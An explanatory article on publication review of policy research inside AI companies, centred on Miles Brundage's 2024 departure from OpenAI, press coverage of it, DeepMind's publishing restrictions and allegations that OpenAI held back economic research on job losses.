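# Publication limits on policy research inside AI companies as a reason to leave

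## What did Miles Brundage say about publishing when he left OpenAI?

In-house policy research is work by an AI developer's own employees on the social effects, regulation or governance of AI. Much of the argument about it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A policy researcher at one of these companies can see systems before the public does and can advise the people in charge directly. In return, the researcher accepts publication review, the checks a company requires before an employee's research may appear in public. The company often has a financial stake in the subject of the research.

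On 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on policy for more than six years, and gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons. His complaint carries some weight because he had helped write the publishing rules. The central passage on publishing is only two sentences in a post of thousands of words, but much of the later commentary relies on it.

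### His work at OpenAI

Brundage described his career in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He earned a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, held a postdoctoral post at Oxford and worked for a while at the US Department of Energy. At OpenAI he started as a research scientist on the Policy team, became Head of Policy Research and finished as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the executives and the board. By OpenAI's definition, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that works largely on its own and does most of the work people get paid for better than they can, according to *End of an Era*, an article about the resignation in the newsletter Obsolete. Brundage used "AGI readiness" to mean being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He thought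 that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and neither was the world. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial.

Brundage led two teams, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness. He credited them with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outside experts look for ways to make a model misbehave, and with driving the first several system cards, which are reports published with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The teams also published on the social implications of language models and AI agents, on the regulation of frontier AI, and on compute governance, or policy aimed at the computing hardware AI needs. Although this is his own account of his record, it shows that OpenAI had let employees publish on how governments should regulate companies like OpenAI, so he cannot have been complaining of a ban on the whole subject.

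### The argument for leaving

Brundage's conclusion was that he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. He supported it with three considerations, which contain five separate claims.

Brundage first said that he didn't have time for research topics he thought were important. He believed that some of them would have more effect if he worked on them elsewhere.

Brundage made the claim about publishing under the same heading, almost as an explanation of his shortage of time. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people there reviewed its outputs "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He was describing an accumulation of reviewers and concerns, not a ban on particular findings.

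A later passage in the post narrows the complaint further. Brundage listed six areas he wanted to work on next:

- assessing and forecasting AI progress
- regulation of frontier safety and security
- the economic effects of AI
- faster development of beneficial applications
- compute governance
- what he called AI "grand strategy", the large question of how humanity should steer the technology

He then said that he had already published on all six, before and during his time at OpenAI. He expected leaving to change the angle he took and how quickly he shared his findings. Together, the two passages suggest that review made him slower and less candid on subjects where he could already publish something.

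Brundage next said that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He had tried, but he was sure that some bias had crept in. His job also created perceived bias, which is when readers discount a claim because of who employs or pays its author, whether or not the claim is distorted. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the financial conflicts of interest. His main example was his belief that AI capabilities were improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act faster. He had noticed that people often dismiss such warnings as hype when they come from a company.

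Finally, Brundage said he had done much of what he came to OpenAI to do. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness to handle powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps he saw in OpenAI's readiness, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

Brundage wrote that it was hard to say which of these reasons mattered most, that they were related and that each had played some part. He did not single out publication limits as the reason he resigned. But in the short summary at the top of the post, he listed more freedom to publish as one of three things he wanted, along with more independence and more time for issues that affect the whole industry. His farewell message to colleagues opens with the same point about publishing.

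### What he conceded

Brundage made three concessions in the same sentence in which he said that the constraints had become too much for him. He said he had not always agreed with OpenAI's stance on publication review, which implies that he sometimes had. He thought it reasonable for companies to place some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy. With the words "for me", he was describing his own situation. He accepted the system in principle, but it no longer suited what he wanted to do.

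He also did not tell others to leave OpenAI. He wrote that a job there was among the most impactful things most people could hope for, and that in many or most cases people should take one. But he thought some policy research is better done externally, and that this is more often true of policy research than of safety and security work. He added that OpenAI still needs some people inside who push for good policy positions, and that independent safety research is valuable too.

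Brundage's mild tone is weak evidence that the constraints were light. He was still an employee when he posted, with two days to go, and OpenAI had offered to support his next project. He thanked 29 people for comments on earlier versions, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, though there is no sign that anyone asked him to soften anything. The newsletter Obsolete hypothesized, on indirect evidence, that a safety-minded employee with real grievances might keep them quiet on leaving because loud criticism would put off the conscientious recruits the company most needs. It also acknowledged that Brundage may have had few complaints.

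### How the press reported it

The coverage left out most of these concessions and made the complaint stronger. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) reported in Fortune that the company had placed "increasingly restrictive limits on what he could say in published research". Brundage did not say that OpenAI had tightened its rules, though he implied a change over time when he wrote that the company was "now" so high-profile and that the constraints "have become" too much. The same rules can become more of a burden when a company becomes famous and more departments want to read each draft, or when a researcher's own plans outgrow them. Meyer's phrase also suggests control over what Brundage said about his topics, while Brundage had written about which topics he could publish on. The line about a different "angle" gives Meyer's reading a little support.

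McKay wrote of "growing constraints on publishing research" in *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*, for the AI news site Maginative. This is closer to what Brundage wrote, but it again describes the constraints themselves as growing. In *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, Rafieyan reported for Business Insider that Brundage had referred to disagreements over which research he was allowed to publish. That suggests disputes over particular studies, but Brundage had mentioned only a general disagreement with the company's stance on review. Obsolete strayed furthest from his wording, writing that OpenAI "was policing his publications too harshly", but it printed his full sentence directly above, so readers could compare the two.

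CNBC made the opposite mistake and left out publication review. Its report, which also ran as NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, listed opportunity cost, bias and a finished task as Brundage's primary reasons. OpenAI told CNBC that it fully supported his decision to pursue policy research outside industry. Neither that statement nor the one Meyer quoted mentions publishing.

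None of these reporters identified a paper that OpenAI had blocked. Brundage didn't either, and he gave no example of a finding that reviewers had cut or a draft they had delayed. The closest example in his post is a paper on "levels of AI", a framework for describing degrees of capability in place of a single AGI threshold. His team had been working on it, and he hoped that he and OpenAI could publish it soon. He presented it as unfinished work and did not suggest that anyone was obstructing it.

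### Speaking up is a separate matter

Alongside the post, Brundage shared on X the message he had sent to his colleagues. Rafieyan took from it a "prevailing sentiment" inside OpenAI that speaking up has big downsides and that only some people can do it. In the full text, which Obsolete transcribed from his screenshots, Brundage disagreed with that view. Some colleagues had told him they were sad to see him go and appreciated his willingness to raise concerns, and he thought their compliment assumed it. He wrote that people almost always overestimate the downsides of speaking up, and that employees have an obligation to speak their minds, perhaps most of all when it is hard.

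The passage is about debate inside the company, on its internal channels and in its meetings. The message is not evidence of censored research, because publication review applies to what staff release outside the company. An employer can welcome internal debate and still restrict publication. By Brundage's account, OpenAI was doing something like that in his case, since he could tell the board what he thought but could not readily publish it.

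Brundage's statement does offer a little evidence about whether employees held back concerns. If several employees believed that raising them was risky, some may have kept quiet, whatever the actual risk was. Brundage was also a senior adviser whose job was to point out gaps, and a junior researcher might have faced different consequences. But the evidence is second-hand, because he was inferring what employees believed from the kind remarks of an unstated number of people.

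### The end of the team

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. The team's former Economic Research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. A dispute over publication later arose in that group. The other members joined various teams, and OpenAI planned to move some projects to a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later dissolved that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere. 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, dated this to February 2026 and reported in July that Achiam was also leaving.

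Meyer thought the reorganisation might also help explain the resignation. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years as OpenAI hired senior policy figures with backgrounds in government and political campaigns, and Meyer thought losing the economists may have been the last straw. Brundage did not mention this in his post and did not immediately answer Fortune's questions. Meyer's explanation is a plausible guess, and it could be true alongside the reasons Brundage gave.

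### What would have to be true

Brundage offered his premises as reasons for his own choice. Other researchers can rely on them only if they are true beyond his case, and each premise depends on different facts.

The point about time holds only if OpenAI could not or would not free him for the research he had in mind, and leaving would. It is far from obvious that leaving would, because Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit, had never founded one, and was asking for help with management and fundraising, which take time away from research. The relevant evidence is what he went on to publish and how soon. He has since become founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the institute's case for independent audits of AI companies on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

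Brundage's claim that he had already given most of his advice implies that another year of advising would have added little. That could be because the executives had listened and were acting on it, or because they had listened and would not act. Brundage did not say which. One X user quoted by Obsolete concluded that they weren't listening, because Brundage would surely have new things to say in future. Either way, the claim would not stay true for long, since the systems keep changing and somebody has to give new advice.

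Actual and perceived bias need different tests. If the bias is real, company researchers should reach conclusions more favourable to their employers than outsiders do on the same questions, and leaving should reduce the difference. Old friendships and new funding could sustain the bias after they leave, and Brundage had not decided whether to accept OpenAI's support for his later work. If there is perceived bias, readers should trust the same claim less when it carries a company's name, and more once its author has resigned. Brundage expected some people to still think he was too sympathetic to industry.

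Brundage accepted that he would lose some information about the state of the art, but he judged that public sources were enough to support his argument for a sense of urgency. They may not be enough for research that depends on unreleased models or internal data.

The premise about publishing is the hardest to check. It holds only if review delayed, altered or stopped work that Brundage would otherwise have released, and did so more than security and trade secrets require. Comparing drafts with their published versions would settle the matter, as would dated records of reviewers' objections, but the company holds both. The next best evidence is testimony from other researchers, especially if they can say which paper was affected and how they know. Some of the effect may leave no trace, because researchers who expect objections may avoid a topic or soften a claim before any reviewer objects.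 If OpenAI's prominence caused the limits, as Brundage's explanation suggests, people who published there in its quieter years should remember an easier process, and other developers should have become stricter as they grew. He did not say who reviewed his drafts, on what grounds they could object or how long they took, so readers cannot judge whether the reviews were unfair or just slow.

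## How does an AI company control what its researchers publish?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the review policy that Brundage helped write. Anthropic has published a general rule about which kinds of research it releases, but not the steps a draft goes through. Most of what outsiders know about Google DeepMind's process comes from current and former staff. Any account of how a policy paper gets from idea to release is thus partly a reconstruction. Roughly, someone chooses a topic, obtains data and time, and gets a manager's agreement. The draft then goes to reviewers, who may include lawyers, security staff, the communications team and executives. The order probably varies between companies, and well-known researchers may be able to negotiate exemptions from some steps.

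### Before there is a draft

A company can stop a paper most easily before anyone starts it. A manager can decline a topic or assign the team other work, and neither leaves a rejected manuscript. Outsiders see at most a gap in what the company publishes, which could have many innocent explanations.

A company can also control research by limiting access to data. A study of how people use a chatbot needs usage records, and the company decides who may see them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes an allegation that Meta also discouraged researchers from collecting data. The public learned of this only because four Meta staff gave internal documents to the US Congress to support a claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They reported that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive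 data, including data on children using its virtual-reality devices, to avoid regulatory concerns. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta answered that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the account of the lawyers' advice is right, the company had no findings to block because the researchers never collected the data.

Staff time is easier to observe because job changes often become public. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, from July 2026, relays a Financial Times report that most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, had moved to other work within a year. The newspaper relied partly on its own analysis of job moves. Outsiders could use the same method to notice a company winding down a policy team, although the AlphaFold case was a change of research strategy and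 did not involve policy research.

A manager's approval may be easier to get than that of senior leadership. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years there and at Google Brain, which had merged into it. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that his day-to-day managers had supported him in every way possible, but he disagreed with the leadership above them. This is one former employee's account, and Google has not published a procedure to compare it with.

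### Review of the draft

The best-known account of formal review is an April 2025 Financial Times article about Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the article cited seven current and former scientists and reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. An Investing.com summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), says that certain papers face a six-month embargo and that several approvals are required. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the embargo lasts up to six months and links the stricter process to papers that competitors might find useful. It adds that DeepMind refused to release some papers at all, including ones unflattering to Gemini, Google's main AI model, and ones exposing rivals' flaws.

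According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, a personal blog, DeepMind replied that the changes give researchers clarity early on. DeepMind seems to accept that the rules changed and to dispute only that the change was bad.

Carlini's post appeared a month before the Financial Times article and is consistent with it. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had kept publishing only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He added that to outsiders he might have seemed to be publishing just fine. Steady publication is therefore weak evidence that review is light. He also argued that scientific papers should not read like press releases or be hedged like legal briefs, which suggests that communications staff and lawyers influenced the wording. But he declined to make his specific complaints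 public, so he did not identify any sentence that was changed.

Carlini works on security and privacy, and the embargo seems aimed at technical advances, so neither account is mainly about policy research. A paper on unemployment or licensing rarely contains much that a competitor could copy, so protecting DeepMind's technical lead would be a poor explanation for delaying one by six months.

Whoever the reviewers are, the draft can come out of review in several conditions:

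- They approve it. Readers see a normal paper and cannot tell how much work the approval took.
- They ask for edits. Readers can detect these only if an earlier draft leaks or the authors have already posted a preprint.
- They delay it. An old end date on the data is a hint, but academic papers are slow too.
- They let the authors publish without the company's name. Readers who know where an author works can notice the missing affiliation.
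- They refuse. There is usually no trace unless a researcher talks about it.

Outsiders can measure a delay properly only when a company has promised to publish a document by a certain point. Google and other companies promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how developers built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later. British lawmakers could complain because Google had made a promise, but companies don't promise dates for policy papers.

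The company's name on a paper matters because readers may treat it as an endorsement. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* describes a paper in AI Magazine that argued AI could feasibly wipe out humanity. Marcus Hutter, a senior researcher at DeepMind, wrote it with researchers at Oxford, and DeepMind distanced itself from the work. Hutter also held an honorary professorship in Australia, so he had another affiliation to publish under. Using another affiliation can be a decent compromise because the argument stays the same. It is less suitable for a study that depends on company data, because readers need to know where the data came from.

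Anthropic has agreed to unusually clear publishing terms with at least one employee. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined to help design the character of its model Claude, settled them before he started. He needs the company's sign-off for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications team informally updated. He showed them the post describing these terms before he published it.

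Carlini, who moved to Anthropic, also received assurances about publishing. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same. Both men had established reputations before they joined. Their terms show that a frontier developer can tolerate a narrow form of review, but a new graduate on a policy team may not have the same agreement.

### Reasons for saying no

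A reviewer can have good reasons to stop a paper, and the same decision can serve several purposes. The reason most particular to AI is misuse. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a literature review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, starts from the problem that AI findings can contribute to catastrophic risk, which makes it hard to decide how widely to share results, methods and models. Anthropic reasons similarly in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It generally does not publish capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems better at tasks in general, because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities. That also keeps useful methods from competitors, so an outsider cannot separate the safety motive from the commercial one from the rule alone. The essay sorts Anthropic's projects into capabilities research and two kinds of alignment research, which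 is about making AI systems behave as intended. None of these is policy research, so the rule gives little guidance on when Anthropic would hold back a policy paper.

An AI company may restrict publication to protect trade secrets or privacy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for published risk reports with some redactions to protect details such as training methods and the organisations the company works with. Redaction is better than silent editing if the company marks where it has removed text. Privacy restricts policy researchers more often than trade secrets do, because their best evidence may be users' private conversations.

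Legal exposure is harder to judge as a reason to restrict publication. A regulator or a claimant can use a company's own study of harm against it, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage even a good study. Protecting the company's commercial image is a weaker justification still. If DeepMind did refuse papers because they were unflattering to Gemini, it was protecting its product by withholding information that customers and regulators would want.

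The last reason is to keep research consistent with the company's lobbying. Obsolete notes that OpenAI formally opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed less than a month before Brundage resigned. If an employee published a paper in favour of such a bill, the bill's supporters could quote it. A policy department would plausibly want to prevent that, though Brundage reported no such case.

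### GPT-2 and the safety argument

In an early public case of withholding for safety, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text, in February 2019 but held back the full model over concerns about malicious use. In the meantime it published papers about the model, including one on policy implications that Brundage co-wrote. OpenAI later released a partial version, and then the full model some months after that. A staged release is meant to let people study a weaker version, and look for abuse, before the stronger one is available to everybody.

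Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) describes the objections to withholding GPT-2. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to release would attract press coverage. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release GPT-2, arguing that its importance outweighed the risks. In a 2025 post on safety, OpenAI largely agreed with those critics, saying its worries about misuse had been excessive. Brundage, who had left the company by then, accused it of rewriting history.

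OpenAI's caution may have been reasonable even though no disaster followed the release, because the company could not have known the outcome in advance. The case shows how hard it is to check a safety reason for withholding work, even in hindsight. Outsiders could at least argue about this one, because OpenAI announced what it was withholding and why, and eventually released it. An employee whose policy paper stalls in review usually cannot tell the public what is being withheld or why, or release the paper later.

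### Control without a veto

A company that never refused a paper could still greatly affect what its staff publish, through self-censorship among other things. Carlsmith expected social pressure to affect what he said even under his generous terms, and he thought the extra scrutiny company employees face can discourage them from speaking on a subject at all. He said he would treat being unable to do the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

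Two episodes at OpenAI could have taught its staff to be careful about what they write and say, though both rest on second-hand accounts. Obsolete repeats a report that Sam Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from the board over an academic paper that he felt was too critical of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Toner was a director, so this was not publication review, but employees could still have taken it as a warning. OpenAI also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the company mainly accused him of leaking but also objected to his conversations with outsiders, including a think tank, about his view that AGI would probably become a government project. Aschenbrenner maintained that such conversations were normal at OpenAI. Zvi had seen no denial, but he said his own criticism depended on Aschenbrenner's account being true and complete.

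The reporting line matters because whoever runs a research team's parent department usually influences its budget, hiring and promotions. OpenAI's chief economist reports to its chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*, which cites WIRED. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes a plan at Google to move a 90-person team out of DeepMind. The team assessed the risks and social impact of AI, including the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared the move would harm their work, according to the Wall Street Journal, which saw an internal email and message-board discussions. Moving the team away from the people who build the models could make access harder, but it could also make the team more independent of them.

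Anthropic put three research teams into the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, now Head of Public Benefit. One tests the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and the others study societal impacts and economics. The institute aims to study AI's effects from inside a frontier developer and publish the findings. The Decoder reports that it has around 30 staff and that Clark told The Verge he had "no concerns" about research funding. A co-founder can defend a team against other executives better than most managers can, but Clark is still an executive of the company his team is studying.

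Hiring can bias research without anyone behaving badly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how industries have funded academics whose honest views already suited the industry, and then let them work without interference. An AI company could hire its own researchers the same way, and they could all truthfully say that nobody had interfered with their work.

Agreements that staff sign can bind them after they leave. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to accept lifelong non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose their vested equity, which for many was most of their pay. The newsletter *Obsolete* dates the practice to at least 2019. The terms became public because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left and talked to Kelsey Piper of Vox. OpenAI then emailed some former employees to release them. Soon afterwards, the post *Non-Disparagement Canaries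 for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release, and invited those who were free to speak to say so. Since the agreement also covered its own existence, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was satisfied or bound by it. The silence of earlier leavers is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI treated its researchers well. Brundage left five months after the disclosure, so the old terms are a less likely explanation for his restraint.

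When OpenAI (2026) published its Raising Concerns Policy, it said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy itself lets staff report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first, and forbids retaliation for doing so in good faith. It lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. Its appendix for the European Union recognises limited legal protection for going public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time.

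The policy does not list a suppressed finding among its examples of safety concerns. The examples are not exhaustive, so a researcher could probably still report one, but the report would go to an official rather than to the paper's would-be readers. Publishing a full whistleblowing policy is itself unusual. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs, while Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral have published only fragments or nothing.

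### A test for distortion

Asking whether the same rule would have stopped an equally sensitive but favourable finding can help distinguish a defensible restriction from a distorting one. If it would have, the company is protecting the material; otherwise it is protecting the conclusion, and the result is selective publication, in which favourable findings are published more readily than unfavourable ones. Some invented pairs show how to apply this test.

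| Reason for the restriction | Paper the company stops | Favourable paper it should also stop |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | A model gives hazardous help in biology, with details | The model is excellent at biology, with the same details |
| Trade secrets | A secret training method increases bias | The same method increases accuracy |
| Privacy | Private chats show emotional dependence | The same chats show time saved at work |
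| Legal exposure | An estimate of harm, on thin evidence | An estimate of benefit, on equally thin evidence |
| Commercial image | A comparison that the company's model loses | A comparison that it wins |
| Lobbying position | An argument for a pending bill | An argument against the same bill |

A company could pass the test in the first three rows by applying a consistent rule. It could pass in the last row by barring its staff from publishing on any pending legislation, though this would somewhat limit public debate. Restrictions that protect commercial image fail almost by definition, because no company blocks a paper for making it look good.

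The reports about DeepMind are mixed. Fortune notes that when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". If DeepMind was refusing to publish unflattering comparisons in the same period, it was treating good and bad results differently, although a product announcement may reveal less than a research paper. But DeepMind also reportedly refused papers on rivals' flaws, which would have made Google look better, so it may have wanted to avoid quarrels as much as to promote Gemini.

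The test also applies to standards of evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies of Facebook's effects. An internal Meta study of well-being counted a benefit as statistically significant if the p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, was below 0.1. Later research on the 2020 US election, which Meta carried out with outside collaborators, corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after. The researchers treated this as not significant, though it would have met the well-being study's threshold. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and these were different studies, so the comparison does not show that anyone tilted the result. But a reviewer who demanded extra checks only for bad news would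 produce the same pattern, so outsiders should look for it.

Some unfavourable findings have no favourable counterpart to compare them with. For example, a working method for getting past a model's safeguards is both embarrassing and dangerous, and a company may reasonably withhold it until it has fixed the problem. Rules that treat favourable and unfavourable findings the same way can also benefit the company. A ban on all research into children's use of a product would do so if most of the findings would have been unfavourable.

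Outsiders can rarely tell from a single paper whether a company blocked it because of its findings, since they can't see the rejected draft and there may be no equivalent paper with favourable results. A more practical test is to compare a favourable paper that the company released with work that staff say was blocked, and check whether both used the same kind of data in the same detail. Companies could make this comparison unnecessary by having reviewers approve the data and methods before anyone knows the results.

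## What evidence is there that OpenAI held back or shaped its policy research?

Nobody has publicly produced an OpenAI policy paper that reviewers blocked, or drafts that show what they changed. The evidence consists of remarks by former staff, a magazine investigation that relied heavily on anonymous sources, an internal paper that OpenAI does not seem to have released, and a dispute over something a board member wrote elsewhere. Several of OpenAI's own publications point the other way, because they contain findings or proposals that a company guarding its image might have preferred to keep quiet.

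### The economic research team

The most serious allegation concerns the economists who had belonged to Brundage's AGI Readiness team. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on the economic harm AI could do. Four anonymous sources told the magazine that frustration over this had led at least two members of the economic research team to leave. Other outlets repeated the story, some under headlines about silencing research or hiding the truth, but they relied on WIRED's reporting and add no independent evidence.

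Secondhand accounts name only one of the people who left, Tom Cunningham. He had worked at Facebook and Twitter before joining OpenAI as a data scientist in 2023, and he moved to economic research in 2024. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that he left in September 2025, frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In a farewell message to colleagues, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

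Cunningham was on the team, so he was in a good position to know. But the public has seen only a few words of the message, relayed by WIRED's sources. Those words describe a pressure without saying how often the team gave in to it, and they don't mention a particular paper.

The more specific claims are anonymous. eWeek reports that insiders told WIRED OpenAI had grown more cautious about work on downsides such as job displacement and preferred to promote positive findings. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, adds that an economist who had previously worked with OpenAI said the company was increasingly publishing work that flattered its own technology. DigiconAsia reports that WIRED's sources also said OpenAI had cut back on studies like its 2023 paper on the kinds of work most exposed to AI. It is unclear from these retellings how each source knew,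 which matters because someone whose own draft was refused would be a much better witness than someone who had heard about it secondhand.

The coverage gave two examples of favourable research. One found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The other was a September 2025 study of how people around the world use ChatGPT, led by the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. According to Landymore, OpenAI presented the study as proof that ChatGPT created economic value by raising productivity.

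Cunningham co-wrote the second study, and it is the only paper about the use of AI that he lists on his résumé. His staff profile at METR, the nonprofit evaluator where he now works, also mentions it, so he evidently doesn't disown it. His complaint makes more sense if it was about what OpenAI published alongside such studies. A paper on the benefits of ChatGPT can be entirely accurate and still contribute to selective publication if a paper on its harms goes unpublished.

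According to his résumé, since mid-2024 he has also been writing assessments, analysing data and doing new research on the short- and long-run economic effects of AI. That is a lot of work for one listed paper on the subject. But this is only weak evidence that OpenAI held anything back, because companies produce plenty of analysis that they never intend to publish, and research projects fail for ordinary reasons.

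The reporting line gave OpenAI an opportunity to influence the research. Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control who had worked for Bill Clinton, Airbnb and Coinbase. According to DigiconAsia, Lehane also directed OpenAI's lobbying for federal AI rules that would override state rules. A state legislator could cite an OpenAI estimate of heavy job losses to argue for stricter rules, so Lehane's department had a reason to care about what the economists published. None of the secondhand accounts describes him intervening in a paper. The reporting line may also have changed, since an OpenAI job advertisement titled *Economist* lists a post on the team under Finance, though that could just be a category on the careers site.

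### Jason Kwon's reply

Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns on the company's Slack. WIRED saw the message, which makes it the best-documented part of the story. Kwon wrote that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". He argued that OpenAI was not just a research institution but also the leading company putting AI into the world, and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore reports that Kwon wanted the company to build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects.

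This view can be reasonable, since a company that causes a problem should do something about it. An economist who finds that a product threatens call-centre jobs might do more good by helping to design a retraining scheme than by only publishing the estimate. Kwon did not tell anyone to drop a subject, at least in the words WIRED published.

His principle could still distort the record if managers made it a condition for publishing. A paper on lost jobs would have to wait until OpenAI had a solution to offer, while a paper on time saved could be published at once. The wait could last years, because nobody has a good solution to mass unemployment. The rule would therefore treat favourable and unfavourable findings differently, even if every reviewer applied it in good faith. It is not known whether OpenAI ever used the principle this way.

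In response, OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024. He said the team's rigorous analysis helped OpenAI, policymakers and the public understand how AI was affecting the economy, including where it might cause disruption. eWeek describes this as a denial that OpenAI suppressed research, but the words it quotes are less direct. Friedlander described the team's growth and work, while the complaint was about which research OpenAI published. A team can grow, do rigorous work and study disruption while its managers still choose which results to release.

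OpenAI may also have thought that some of the work was not good enough. Job losses are hard to forecast, and a careless forecast from the maker of ChatGPT would be widely reported. That would be a fair reason to hold a paper back, as long as reviewers applied the same standard to the reported time savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day.

### What OpenAI published about jobs

OpenAI's research on jobs is a rough check on the anonymous claims. In *GPTs are GPTs*, from March 2023, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock estimated how many work tasks language models could affect. They counted a task as exposed if a model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a person needed for it without lowering the quality. About 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% at least half. The estimates did not separate tasks where AI would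 help a worker from tasks where it would replace one.

Pamela Mishkin, one of the paper's authors, later led the economic research group under Brundage. The paper shows that OpenAI was willing in 2023 to publish figures that many readers would find alarming. It is harder to say whether the figures were bad for the company, because an estimate that a product could transform a fifth of all jobs can worry workers and also attract investors. Anyone who tries to classify OpenAI's papers as favourable or unfavourable to the company will often run into this problem.

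By September 2025 OpenAI was publishing both research and advocacy on AI and work. The research included a study of ChatGPT use that Cunningham co-wrote. In a paper of recommendations, OpenAI (2025) said that people should stay in control of critical decisions and delegate simpler tasks to AI assistants. It compared such norms to electrical codes and aviation checklists, which it credited with making industries safer and more productive. There is nothing wrong with a company publishing advocacy that readers can recognise, but Cunningham worried that the research team was being drawn into advocacy too.

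The strongest evidence that OpenAI did not impose a lasting ban on bad news about jobs came in 2026. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* describes work in which OpenAI economists concluded that 18% of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI. They estimated the near-term effect on different occupations by combining three factors, one of which was how much demand grows when AI makes something cheaper. Cheaper software might lead customers to order so much more that companies hire more engineers, but a company needs only one chief executive, however little the job costs.

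WIRED's sources said OpenAI had cut back on this kind of study. A company determined to hide job losses would not have released it. But the study appeared after WIRED's article, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI was reluctant to publish such work in 2025. The company may have changed its practice because of the criticism, or the study may already have been under way.

OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. It calls the transition "a force we can shape, not simply observe", which is close to what Kwon told his staff. In the report, OpenAI promises to identify where the economy is already changing and to share the data widely. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to that promise by checking whether its later releases cover falling employment as thoroughly as rising productivity.

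In *The “How” and “Why”*, OpenAI's economists explain how they choose their subjects. They start from a strong belief that AI is transformational and already does some valuable work at least as well as trained professionals. They argue that measurement is critical because each new model opens up uses that traditional measures miss. Their belief about AI suits OpenAI's marketing, but an economist who feared mass unemployment could hold it too.

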